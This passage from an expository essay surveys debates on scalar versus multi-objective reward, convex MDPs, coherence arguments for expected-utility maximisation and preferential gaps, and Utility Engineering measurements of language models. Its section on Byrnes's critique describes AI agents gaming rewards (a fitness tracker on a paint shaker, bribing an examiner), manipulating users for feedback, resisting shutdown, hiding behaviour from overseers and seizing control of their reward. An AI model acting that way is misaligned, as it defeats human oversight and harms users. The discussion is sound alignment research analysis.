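A robot that kept separate totals for dirt and noise can recalculate and switch to the gentle plan that evening, while one that stored only the values 6 and 5.4 must try both plans again. Vamplew and colleagues recommend multi-policy learning, in which an agent follows the best policy for its current priorities while learning about policies for priorities it might have later.

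This is a good engineering argument, but it doesn't show that a scalar fails to express what the owner wants. One scalar expressed it before the baby, and another did afterwards. Silver and colleagues also point out that an agent can learn from observations other than its reward, so a robot with a microphone could keep its own record of noise. A vector reward has the advantage of identifying in advance which quantities are likely to matter, but the robot then spends effort learning policies for priorities that nobody may ever adopt.

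Vamplew and colleagues also draw support from animals. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have evolved separate drives for food, water and relief from pain, which work at different speeds. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. Part of the brain may convert these drives into a common currency, they say, but the conversion changes with the animal's condition, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. A scalar reward can also be higher for food when the state includes hunger. So the biological evidence suggests that separate signals are useful to a learner, but it doesn't settle whether a single number could express what the animal pursues.

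"Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" accepts that a scalar reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, imitate others and develop a language, which are all abilities on Silver's list. It argues that subtler uses of language need several objectives, as when a speaker wants to persuade someone without losing their trust. But a speaker with a single long-term goal would also protect that trust if the goal required the other person's help again.

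"Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" argues most strongly that maximising a single reward is dangerous. It compares the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. It also gives a more ordinary example, in which software agents trade electricity for households. An agent that maximises one number might learn to manipulate the market with bluff bids.

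Vamplew and colleagues expect people to get an agent's priorities wrong at first. The engineers of a self-driving car are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, yet someone must decide how to weigh travel time and energy use against the risk of injuring a pedestrian or a dog. If the reward has a separate number for each objective, other people can see the trade-off and change it. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent works out the best policies for a range of possible priorities, selects one and carries it out. An overseer then reviews the result and can revise the priorities, order more training or add an objective that everyone forgot. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks these objectives separately could detect that it lacks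 information about which trade-off people want, and ask someone or shut down.

A list of rewards does not remove the danger by itself. An agent with separate rewards for pebbles and paperclips has no more reason to spare people than an agent with only one of those rewards. The list helps if it includes what matters and the agent lets people revise it. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, and they claim only that having several objectives would make it more transparent. Three of them later restated their position as *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. The narrower title fits the argument better because the parts about safety concern the control claim.

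In the proposed vector-reward scheme, the agent must still choose one policy, and it does so with a utility function that weighs the vector's entries. If the preferences it represents over complete histories satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, some scalar reward would lead to the same choice. The vector is still useful because it preserves information that people need to check the choice or make a different one.

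### One goal as a series of scalar problems

Silver and colleagues describe multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as special cases, and say that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will cover them. Vamplew and colleagues think scalar reward is the special case. A single number is a list of length one, so a method that works for lists of rewards also works for a single reward, but they say the reverse is not true.

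The best defence of scalar reward on this point is *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021), which shows how an algorithm that can only maximise a scalar can solve many problems that no fixed reward expresses. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

If d(s, a) is the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, an ordinary reward gives the policy, as before, a value of

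Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

In a convex MDP, the agent instead minimises a convex function f(d), meaning that f at the average of two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Such functions can express imitating an expert, exploring an environment evenly, and the constrained problems discussed above.

Suppose the owner wants the robot to divide its time equally between the hallway and the kitchen. If h and k are the two shares, with h + k = 1, the robot should minimise f = h² + k², which is 1 if it stays in one room and 0.5 if it divides its time equally. A fixed reward that is higher in one room makes it best to stay in that room, and one that is equal in both makes every division equally good, so no fixed reward singles out the equal division. Zahavy and colleagues prove the general point by noting that every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises,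 but some convex goals have no such policy.

Their solution is a game between two algorithms. One sets the rewards and the other, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, maximises them. After each round, the first algorithm lowers the reward for whatever the robot has done too much of. In this example it can set each room's reward to −2 times that room's share so far. If the robot picks the hallway whenever the rewards are equal, the first five rounds go as follows.

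| Round | Reward for hallway, kitchen | Robot's choice | Average shares so far | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Hallway | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2, 0 | Kitchen | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1, −1 | Hallway | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −1.33, −0.67 | Kitchen | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1, −1 | Hallway | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.52 |

In every round the robot maximises a single number, and its average behaviour approaches the goal. Zahavy and colleagues show that, with suitable algorithms on both sides, the error after K rounds is at most a constant divided by √K. The designer can then turn the average shares into one policy that randomises between actions.

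So Vamplew and colleagues are too quick to say that methods for scalar rewards do not carry over. But the result doesn't support the expression claim, because someone still has to write the goal down as f, and the rewards are only a means of reaching it. This owner's goal violates independence, because staying in the hallway and staying in the kitchen are equally good, while a coin toss between them is better than either. The guarantee also covers only the average over rounds. If f contains a limit on accidents, the policy in a particular round may exceed it, which matters a great deal if training takes place on real roads. Zahavy and colleagues do not claim that the general method is efficient, and for non-convex goals it gives only upper and lower bounds on the best result.

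### Rewards that come from experience

Neither *Reward is enough* nor the convex method specifies which goal a designer should give a system. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) discuss where rewards should come from when agents act in the world for months or years. They observe that language models typically learn from people's judgements of their answers. They call this "prejudgement" because people rate the answers without seeing their consequences, as when an expert rates a cake recipe without tasting the cake. They think this limits what an agent can discover, since raters may not appreciate a strategy better than their own. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether the user liked the cake, how a pupil did in an exam or how much carbon dioxide is in the air.

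Silver and Sutton acknowledge that pursuing a single reward signal does not seem to give people an AI system they can steer reliably, so they separate the claim about intelligence from the claim about control. They propose a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam result. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, in which the upper level changes the reward to satisfy the user and the lower level maximises the current reward. If a system began to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it consumed the Earth's resources.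 They add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

The proposal is closer to that of Vamplew and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Both start from many signals and let people revise how much each one counts. But Silver and Sutton's network merges the signals, so the user may never see the trade-offs it makes. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post, points out that the paper does not explain which signal should take priority when two conflict. The idea has nevertheless attracted investment. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), another blog post, Silver has left DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about a billion dollars.

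In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with much of the forecast but rejects the remedy. He goes through the examples. An agent whose reward depends on the user's step count could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could gather money in case it proved useful, or bribe the examiner. If the user's feedback is part of the reward, the agent gains by forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

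Byrnes thinks the upper level does not help. He imagines it choosing among reward functions with a hundred adjustable weights, one for each measured quantity. If every reward function in that family would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously, choosing among them more carefully will not make the agent safe. He expects developers to correct bad behaviour for some time by switching the agent off, changing the reward and retraining it. He expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

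Byrnes has a second worry, which would remain even if the reward were right. Agents of this kind judge their plans with a learned estimate of value, and that estimate can differ from the reward in new situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse a drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. An agent might likewise act to prevent its own reward from changing what it wants.

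Neither objection depends on the reward being a scalar. A tracker on a paint shaker gives a false step count whether that count is the only output or one entry in a list. The designer's version of the Markov Reward Theorem has the same limit because it defines rewards over what the designer observes, so two histories that look identical to the designer must receive the same reward, however different they are for the person wearing the tracker.

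Silver and Sutton's hope therefore depends on human concern influencing the reward function before the agent can control the signs of that concern. Byrnes's argument that every available reward is dangerous rests on examples and on his reading of a short sketch, which he says he may have misread. But Silver and Sutton do not specify a reward that avoids the problems in his examples, and they agree that the approach raises some safety risks and needs more research.

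In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that the problem might limit itself, because if agents learned to write research papers that only looked good, developers would have to fix this before the agents could become very capable. Byrnes replied that a person could withhold the reward until the results were beyond doubt, for example until the agent's profits were in the bank. He argued that this would be enough to train a profitable agent but would not stop a more capable one from seizing control of the reward.

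### What supporters and critics can take from the theorems

If someone's preferences over lotteries of complete histories satisfy the vNM axioms, a scalar represents them, however many things the person cares about. Supporters of scalar reward can therefore use the theorems to reject the common objection that a single number is too simple to capture everything people value. A critic who calls a goal inexpressible has to name the axiom it breaks and explain why breaking it is reasonable. Vamplew and colleagues can do this for lexicographic goals, but not for the goal of the owner who wanted each evening to be both fairly clean and fairly quiet.

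Supporters can also keep the reward hypothesis as a working assumption. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues credit it with starting the research programme behind many of the field's best results. They compare it to the Church-Turing thesis, the assumption that frames the study of computation.

A critic can answer that reducing many considerations to one number depends on the axioms, which nobody has to accept for every goal. The critic can add that even when a goal satisfies every axiom, the theorems start from a complete ranking, which a designer seldom has. They guarantee that an owner with settled preferences has some exchange rate between noise and dirt, but a designer can't learn from them whether it is 0.2 patches per minute or 1. While the owner is still deciding, it is sensible to record noise and dirt separately, even if a single number would eventually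 be enough.

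## The claim that advanced AI must maximise expected utility

This claim is a prediction that a sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, whatever its designers trained it to do. The claims about coherent goals and scalar reward instead concern what people could specify for a machine. Supporters of the prediction rely on the coherence argument.

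1. If no utility function represents an agent's preferences, the agent will in some situations follow a dominated strategy. This means that it could have followed another strategy that was better in some respect it cares about and worse in none.
2. Advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser.

### Where the argument comes from

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this claim in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI. He presented the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". In 2008 he explained that a vulnerability makes a system lose resources without any benefit. One of his examples is a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides between the three cities.

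Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, extended the idea from cycles to exchange rates in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No exchange rate fits all her trades, because she would have to value an orange at 4 apples or more in the first and at 3 or less in the others. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent never wastes anything it values, some set of exchange rates always fits its choices. He describes this as one of a large family of coherence theorems that all point towards expected utility.

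Finding a rate that fits an agent's choices does not show that the agent has one. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000. Any price between those two figures fits his choices, though he may never have thought of a price. Yudkowsky also concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He adds that people may be unable to spot a powerful machine's mistakes, in which case the machine would still look coherent to them.

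### What the cited theorems prove

A representation theorem alone does not establish line 1. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies that no utility function represents an agent that breaks an axiom. It does not follow that the agent will lose anything, because the theorem is not about trades or losses. Showing that the agent will lose something requires a separate argument for each axiom.

Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown proposal relies on preferential gaps, concludes in *There are no coherence theorems* (posted in 2023 under the name EJT) that none of the theorems people cite for line 1 supports it.

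| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Expected utility represents preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of this kind | Any link to dominated strategies |
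| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them by a non-standard rule | Any condition on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any condition on preferences |
| Complete Class Theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

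The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to supporting the claim, because it does concern domination. But it applies only to agents that already satisfy two of the four axioms.

Thornley finds two gaps in Omohundro's derivation, which leaves out completeness and continuity. Ignoring completeness leads Omohundro to treat preferences without cycles as if they were transitive. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, its preferences contain no cycle but are still not transitive.

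Several readers objected to the title of Thornley's post because the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about coherence in some sense. Thornley replied that readers could use the phrase "coherence theorems" as they liked, but that citing these theorems to support line 1 is a mistake. That leaves money-pump arguments, whose conclusions are not theorems because they depend on assumptions about how agents behave.

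### The egg and the album

Completeness matters most here, because an agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility function. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal pots of ten dollar bills would make them prefer that pot. But if they have a preferential gap, they may still prefer neither after the dollar is added. Choosing one of the two, even at random, does not remove the gap.

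In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent. The agent has the egg and a dollar, and knows in advance every choice it will face.

- At node 1, it can keep the egg and the dollar, or give them up and go on to node 2.
- At node 2, it can take the album or the egg without the dollar.

At node 1 the agent may continue, since it does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. At node 2 it may take the egg, since it does not prefer the album to the egg. Neither choice goes against its preferences, but it ends up with only the egg when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

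Thornley points out that the agent's preferences allow this result but do not force it. The agent can avoid it by following a policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it rules out the egg alone and takes the album. It loses nothing by doing so, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the policy forbids the egg at node 2 and the agent prefers the egg to the only other option. By transitivity, that option is also worse than the egg plus the dollar, which the agent had at node 1. The agent would have foreseen that everything at node 2 was worse than what it had, and would have stayed at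 node 1.

The details of the policy matter. John Wentworth had proposed that an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This avoids Chang's pump, but the agent would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar, so it would miss the dollar. Thornley had to amend his own policy after a reader raised the problem of bad luck. Someone might turn down $50 in favour of a lottery ticket they like better. If the ticket loses and a friend then offers them $49 for it, the original policy forbids them to accept, because $49 is worse than the $50 they turned down. The amended policy applies only if the agent has not learned the result of a gamble since turning down the earlier option.

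### Whether the past may count

Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that aims to show that the axioms of expected utility theory are requirements of rationality. His reply to the objection that some agents escape the pump starts from the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational. At node 2 the agent can no longer get both the egg and the dollar, so taking the egg alone cannot be irrational. But the two choices together are irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, so the choice at node 1 must be irrational. From this he derives a general rule against giving up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something incomparable to it. An agent that obeys the rule can then face a second pump, in which its preferences compel it to lose at every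 step.

Thornley answers that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will never let options they have passed up affect their choices. A system that follows his policy is a counterexample, and it has a good reason to do so. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a similar objection to Gustafsson's pump for cyclical preferences, in which the agent treats each trade as if it were the last.

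A reader of Thornley's post also objected to the rule itself. If someone can't compare apples with bananas, a tiny risk of getting a slightly worse banana does not make a good banana better than an apple. Such a risk could break a tie if the person valued the two equally, but here the person can't compare them.

Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan because one made it. That chapter may well bear on whether resolute choice is rational, but the coherence argument requires showing that capable systems will not use it, and keeping a record of rejected options is not hard for a computer. The record does take up memory, as one reader objected, and an agent might find a better use for that memory.

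### What the critics of Thornley's post established

A better objection is that the policy gradually makes an agent act as if its preferences were complete. If the agent turns down the album and takes the egg, it can no longer trade the egg for a scratched album, because a scratched album is worse than the one it turned down. From then on it acts as if it preferred the egg to the scratched album. Thornley accepts that the agent must act as if all its preferences were complete once it has faced a wide enough variety of decisions, but he adds that it could take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

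Other readers argued that decision theory treats an agent as a black box, so if its behaviour fits a utility function, nothing else about it matters. Thornley answers that the coherence argument depends on an assumption about what the agent's preferences concern. Suppose a machine pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money, and a capable machine would stop. But it has no reason to stop if it wants to make that sequence of trades. We cannot predict what the machine will do without assuming something about what it wants. Once we make that assumption, we can detect gaps in its preferences from its behaviour, by adding a dollar to one of two options and checking whether it still prefers neither.

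Thornley conceded more on transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, might pick C over A, then pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. An agent that foresees these offers will pick A at the start. But a reader noticed that it would even pay a penny to do so, although it might have chosen C for free if no further offers were coming, so it is paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though not dominated. He also said he had become less convinced that we should assume advanced AI knows its trades in advance, and without that assumption the money pump seems to work. This is a serious concession, because real AI systems will seldom know every offer they are going to get.

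The exchange also produced a weaker version of line 3. An agent with incomplete but transitive preferences could choose a utility function at random from a set and follow it until the current series of choices ends. It strictly prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. One function might rank the egg above the album and another might do the reverse, but both rank the egg and a dollar above the egg alone, so Chang's pump never works on the agent. Thornley thought this roughly matched an existing theorem. Such an agent maximises expected utility within each series of choices, but no single utility function describes it across every series.

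One critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another reader offered several, including a system that would need too many resources to compare everything, one that copies people with incomplete preferences, and one that takes a default action in unfamiliar situations.

Some researchers defend expected utility without line 1. They find the axioms natural and point to the success of theories built on them, such as control theory and game theory. This is a good reason to use expected utility to study goal-directed systems, but it is weaker evidence about what any particular system will do.

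### No money pump for continuity

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a simpler problem with line 1. There are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but nobody has produced one for continuity. The closest is what he calls a quasi-exploitability argument.

Suppose a robot's owner forbids any risk of irreversible harm. Let A be finishing the task, A⁻ finishing it and losing a penny, B staying in the dock and C causing the harm. The robot prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to B, and B to any gamble between A and C. By transitivity, it prefers A⁻ to any such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to remove the risk of harm, whether that risk is one in ten, one in a million or one in a trillion. The robot does not suffer a guaranteed loss, even if paying may look foolish, because each time it gets the lower risk that its owner asked for.

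Bales is sceptical of one reply that a supporter of the coherence argument could make, that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation too. A system that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it, but this would not make it easy to exploit. Someone who promised it infinite value for £100 would have to convince it that the promise was not a lie and that there was no better use for the £100. Bales thinks it is more promising to drop continuity, as in Hausner's theorem, or to keep it only as a simplifying assumption. Dropping continuity makes the model less informative, because it then rules out fewer kinds of behaviour.

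Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness. Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he wants a model of how AI will behave, whereas Thornley asks whether AI will really decide by maximising expected utility. But Bales says that he cannot do justice to the question. He defines preferences as dispositions to choose, which does not by itself make them complete, since a disposition to choose between two options can stay the same when a dollar is added to one of them.

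Gustafsson's book supports Bales's account of the literature, because Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for only the first three axioms. According to Thornley, Gustafsson also acknowledges in a footnote that the book's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. So if the money pump for completeness fails as a prediction about AI, the other arguments cannot make up for that.

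### Whether AI will avoid every exploitation

Line 2 has a plausible defence. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, the market will favour the more competent ones, and AI will help to improve its successors. If exploitability makes a system less competent, these pressures should reduce it. Bales accepts that they probably will, but doubts that they will eliminate it.

Company boards face strong pressure to decide well, yet many decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, majority voting gives the board cyclical preferences, even if each director's preferences are transitive. Boards keep voting this way, so the harm must be small or the benefits large. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions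 between situations, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

An agent gains only limited protection by satisfying the axioms. A flaw in an agent's preferences does it little harm unless someone knows about the flaw, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade, or events happen to present the choices that such a person would offer. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an AI system from someone who lies to it, threatens it or takes advantage of knowing more about the stock market than it does.

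Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent making a system's preferences consistent can't go towards improving its grasp of finance, for example. When an agent describes the world in detail, acting as if it maximises expected utility can be computationally intractable, although it may be able to approximate the result. And an AI system with cyclical preferences might not want its successor to be free of them. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original system thinks makes things worse.

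Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He thinks a weaker version of line 2 can survive, in which AI moves closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations that it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it. This forecast is reasonable, but it describes only a tendency, so an advanced system could still break an axiom in rare situations or wherever its designers deliberately trained it to.

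### From expected utility to reward

If lines 1 and 2 were both true, advanced AI would have a utility function, but the argument doesn't imply that it would also have a Markov reward.

A coffee machine that should make exactly one cup might pay a trader a penny for permission to make a cup, then another penny a minute later to be stopped from making a second. Its preference seems to have reversed, but the trader cannot repeat the deal, because the history now contains a cup. The machine has spent two pennies and made exactly one cup, as it should. Money pumps do not work on any agent that maximises expected utility over histories, so they cannot show that such an agent must satisfy the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

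In one case, the pressure to avoid exploitation even counts against Markov reward. The robot that served a patient and an impatient owner changed its plans overnight because it weighed them equally again every morning. Suppose that on Monday it is due to do the ordinary job on Tuesday, which it values at 0.70. It will pay 0.01 to swap this for the bigger job on Wednesday, which it values at 0.72. On Tuesday it values the ordinary job at 1 and the bigger one at 0.95, so it pays another 0.01 to swap back. Unless it foresees its change of mind, it pays twice and ends up with the job it started with. To protect this robot from exploitation, a designer would have to let it remember its owners' changing weights, and so give up the fifth axiom.

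### How coherent language models are

Researchers can also measure how closely existing systems fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options reversed and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

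They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the answers varied, each utility was a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the predicted chance that a model prefers x to y was

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

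Larger models fitted this pattern better. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest ones, compared with a quarter for random choices. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when the lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and the outcomes were wins by individual candidates. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

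These results are good evidence that the larger models' stated preferences are far from random and nearly transitive. They are much weaker evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model chose and how consistent it was when the wording changed. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap, and a 50–50 split could mean either a gap or indifference. Telling them apart would require improving one option slightly and asking again, as with the egg and the dollar.

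Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on reward. They described 20 small processes in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings, with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of all four situations were closer to what a reward on the endings alone would produce, though this effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. This suggests that the models value some situations for what they lead to. But with rewards only at the end, the test mainly checks that a starting situation is worth the probability-weighted average of its endings. Expected utility already requires this, so a model with a goal like the single cup of coffee could pass.

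The results on time are less favourable to the coherence argument. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum 1 to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the discount for each extra month is large at first and then shrinks. Larger models fitted this curve better. An agent that applies such a curve afresh each month can abandon its plans, like the person who means to wait for $110 but takes $100 when the hundredth day arrives. The experiment asked only about choices made now, so it did not test whether the models would reverse themselves in this way. Still, the results show that models can become more consistent in one respect while moving away from the constant discounting that would keep their plans stable.

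Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict the fitted utilities from a language model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate for larger models, which is some evidence that the models contain information about utility and do not merely act as if they had it. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and on the open questions, up to 40 per cent of the largest models' choices remain unexplained. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The questions concern isolated, hypothetical choices, so they do not test whether a system that acts over many steps would avoid a series of losing trades.

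### Training that rewards varied choices

Some training methods seem to build in a violation of independence. Many reinforcement learning algorithms give an agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied, usually because this helps it to explore. If Q(a) is the value of taking action a, the agent chooses each action with a probability π(a) proportional to exp(βQ(a)), so a large β makes it choose the best action almost every time. Being able to choose then has the value

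V = Σ π(a)Q(a) + H(π)/β,

where H(π) is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner can do the hallway or the kitchen, each worth 1, and β is 1. It picks each room half the time. The entropy of that choice adds 0.69, so the choice is worth 1.69. But the independence axiom implies that an even lottery between two things worth 1 is worth 1.

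Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying independence only to randomness in the environment, such as whether the robot's wheels slip, and not to the agent's own random selection of an action. The bonus then represents the value of choosing for oneself instead of having someone else impose the outcome. He adds further conditions for choices among three or more actions.

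- The relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, and not on what else is available.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if the action were unavailable.
- Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never makes the whole choice worth less.

These conditions, together with expected utility for environmental chance and consistency over time, hold if and only if the agent follows the formulas above for some positive β. Pitis admits that the condition about lost value is strong and that much of the result depends on it. He also admits that his axioms do not explain why choice is valuable. The condition on relative probabilities also gives bad results when options are near-copies. If a language model has eleven equally good answers and ten are paraphrases of each other, it will give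 one of those ten about 91 per cent of the time.

Whether such training breaks the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms therefore depends on whether the independence axiom applies to the agent's own random choices. If it does, the agent violates the axiom at every decision, but if the axiom applies only to chance in the environment, the agent satisfies it. The usual way of training language models on human feedback raises a similar question, because it replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

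Whether a trader can exploit the robot depends on the same ambiguity. Suppose a coin toss will determine which room the robot cleans, and the trader offers to let it choose instead for a price of 0.5. The robot values the purchase, net of the price, at 1.19 and the coin toss at 1, so it will pay more often than not. Whichever room it then picks, paying has halved the designer's original reward from 1 to 0.5, but the robot has gained 0.19 by the objective it learned to maximise.

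## What being representable predicts about behaviour

If the coherence argument succeeded, it would show that advanced AI acts as if it maximised some utility function, but not which one. Without that detail, the conclusion is compatible with anything an AI system might do.

### A reward for every policy

For any policy that picks a definite action in each state, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's reward gives +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it. In a task that never ends, this makes the policy optimal, because +1 at every step is the most any agent can earn.

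If a run can end early, a reward of 1 for obeying the policy and −1 for disobeying it can fail to make the policy optimal. Suppose the policy sends a robot vacuum cleaner straight to its dock, which ends the run with a total of 1. If the robot disobeys once and enters a room where the policy has it clean for five steps, its total is −1 + 5 = 4. A reward of 0 for obeying and −1 for disobeying solves the problem, because no run can then total more than 0. This method also works for policies that depend on the whole history, provided the reward may depend on it too. If every reward is 0, every policy is optimal, including one that acts at random.

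*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses a similar construction to argue that a suitable reward exists for well-behaved AI. Let H be the set of histories in which the system does what its user intends and avoids problems such as harmful side effects. Suppose the system receives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to H. Staying in H is then optimal, as long as some policy can guarantee it. The paper calls this a "simple existence proof" and adds that, in practice, someone still has to represent the reward, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and train an agent that behaves accordingly.

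The construction also works if H contains the histories in which the robot breaks every vase in the house, so knowing that a suitable reward exists doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do.

### The twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this idea against the coherence argument. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that twitches on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the creature actually does after each possible history of the world, and 0 to anything else, it maximises expected utility, although it shows no sign of wanting anything. The same method works for an agent that always takes the option labelled "A".

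Shah distinguishes fitting a utility function from being goal-directed, which roughly means consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. The usual worries about advanced AI concern goal-directed systems, which might gather resources or resist shutdown to reach their goals. A twitching robot does neither, yet its behaviour also fits a utility function. Since every behaviour fits some utility function, the existence of one is no evidence of danger.

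Bales makes a similar objection to the premise, which he calls informativeness, that knowing AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict its actions. His example is an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem cyclical, but its utilities may depend on the time and contain no cycle. It may value a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second and an apple above a carrot at the third.

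This may seem to contradict the Allais example, in which no utility function fitted both of a person's choices. The difference lies in how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the person who takes $2,400 for certain does so because it would be awful to win nothing after turning down a sure thing. We can then treat "nothing, after turning down a sure thing" as a separate outcome and use these utilities:

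| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| $2,500 | 1 |
| $2,400 | 0.96 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing, after turning down a sure thing | −1 |

Both choices now maximise expected utility. In the first, the certain sum has a utility of 0.96 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.954, so the person takes the certain sum. In the second, 34 tickets for $2,400 have an expected utility of 0.326 and 33 tickets for $2,500 have one of 0.33, so the person takes the tickets for $2,500.

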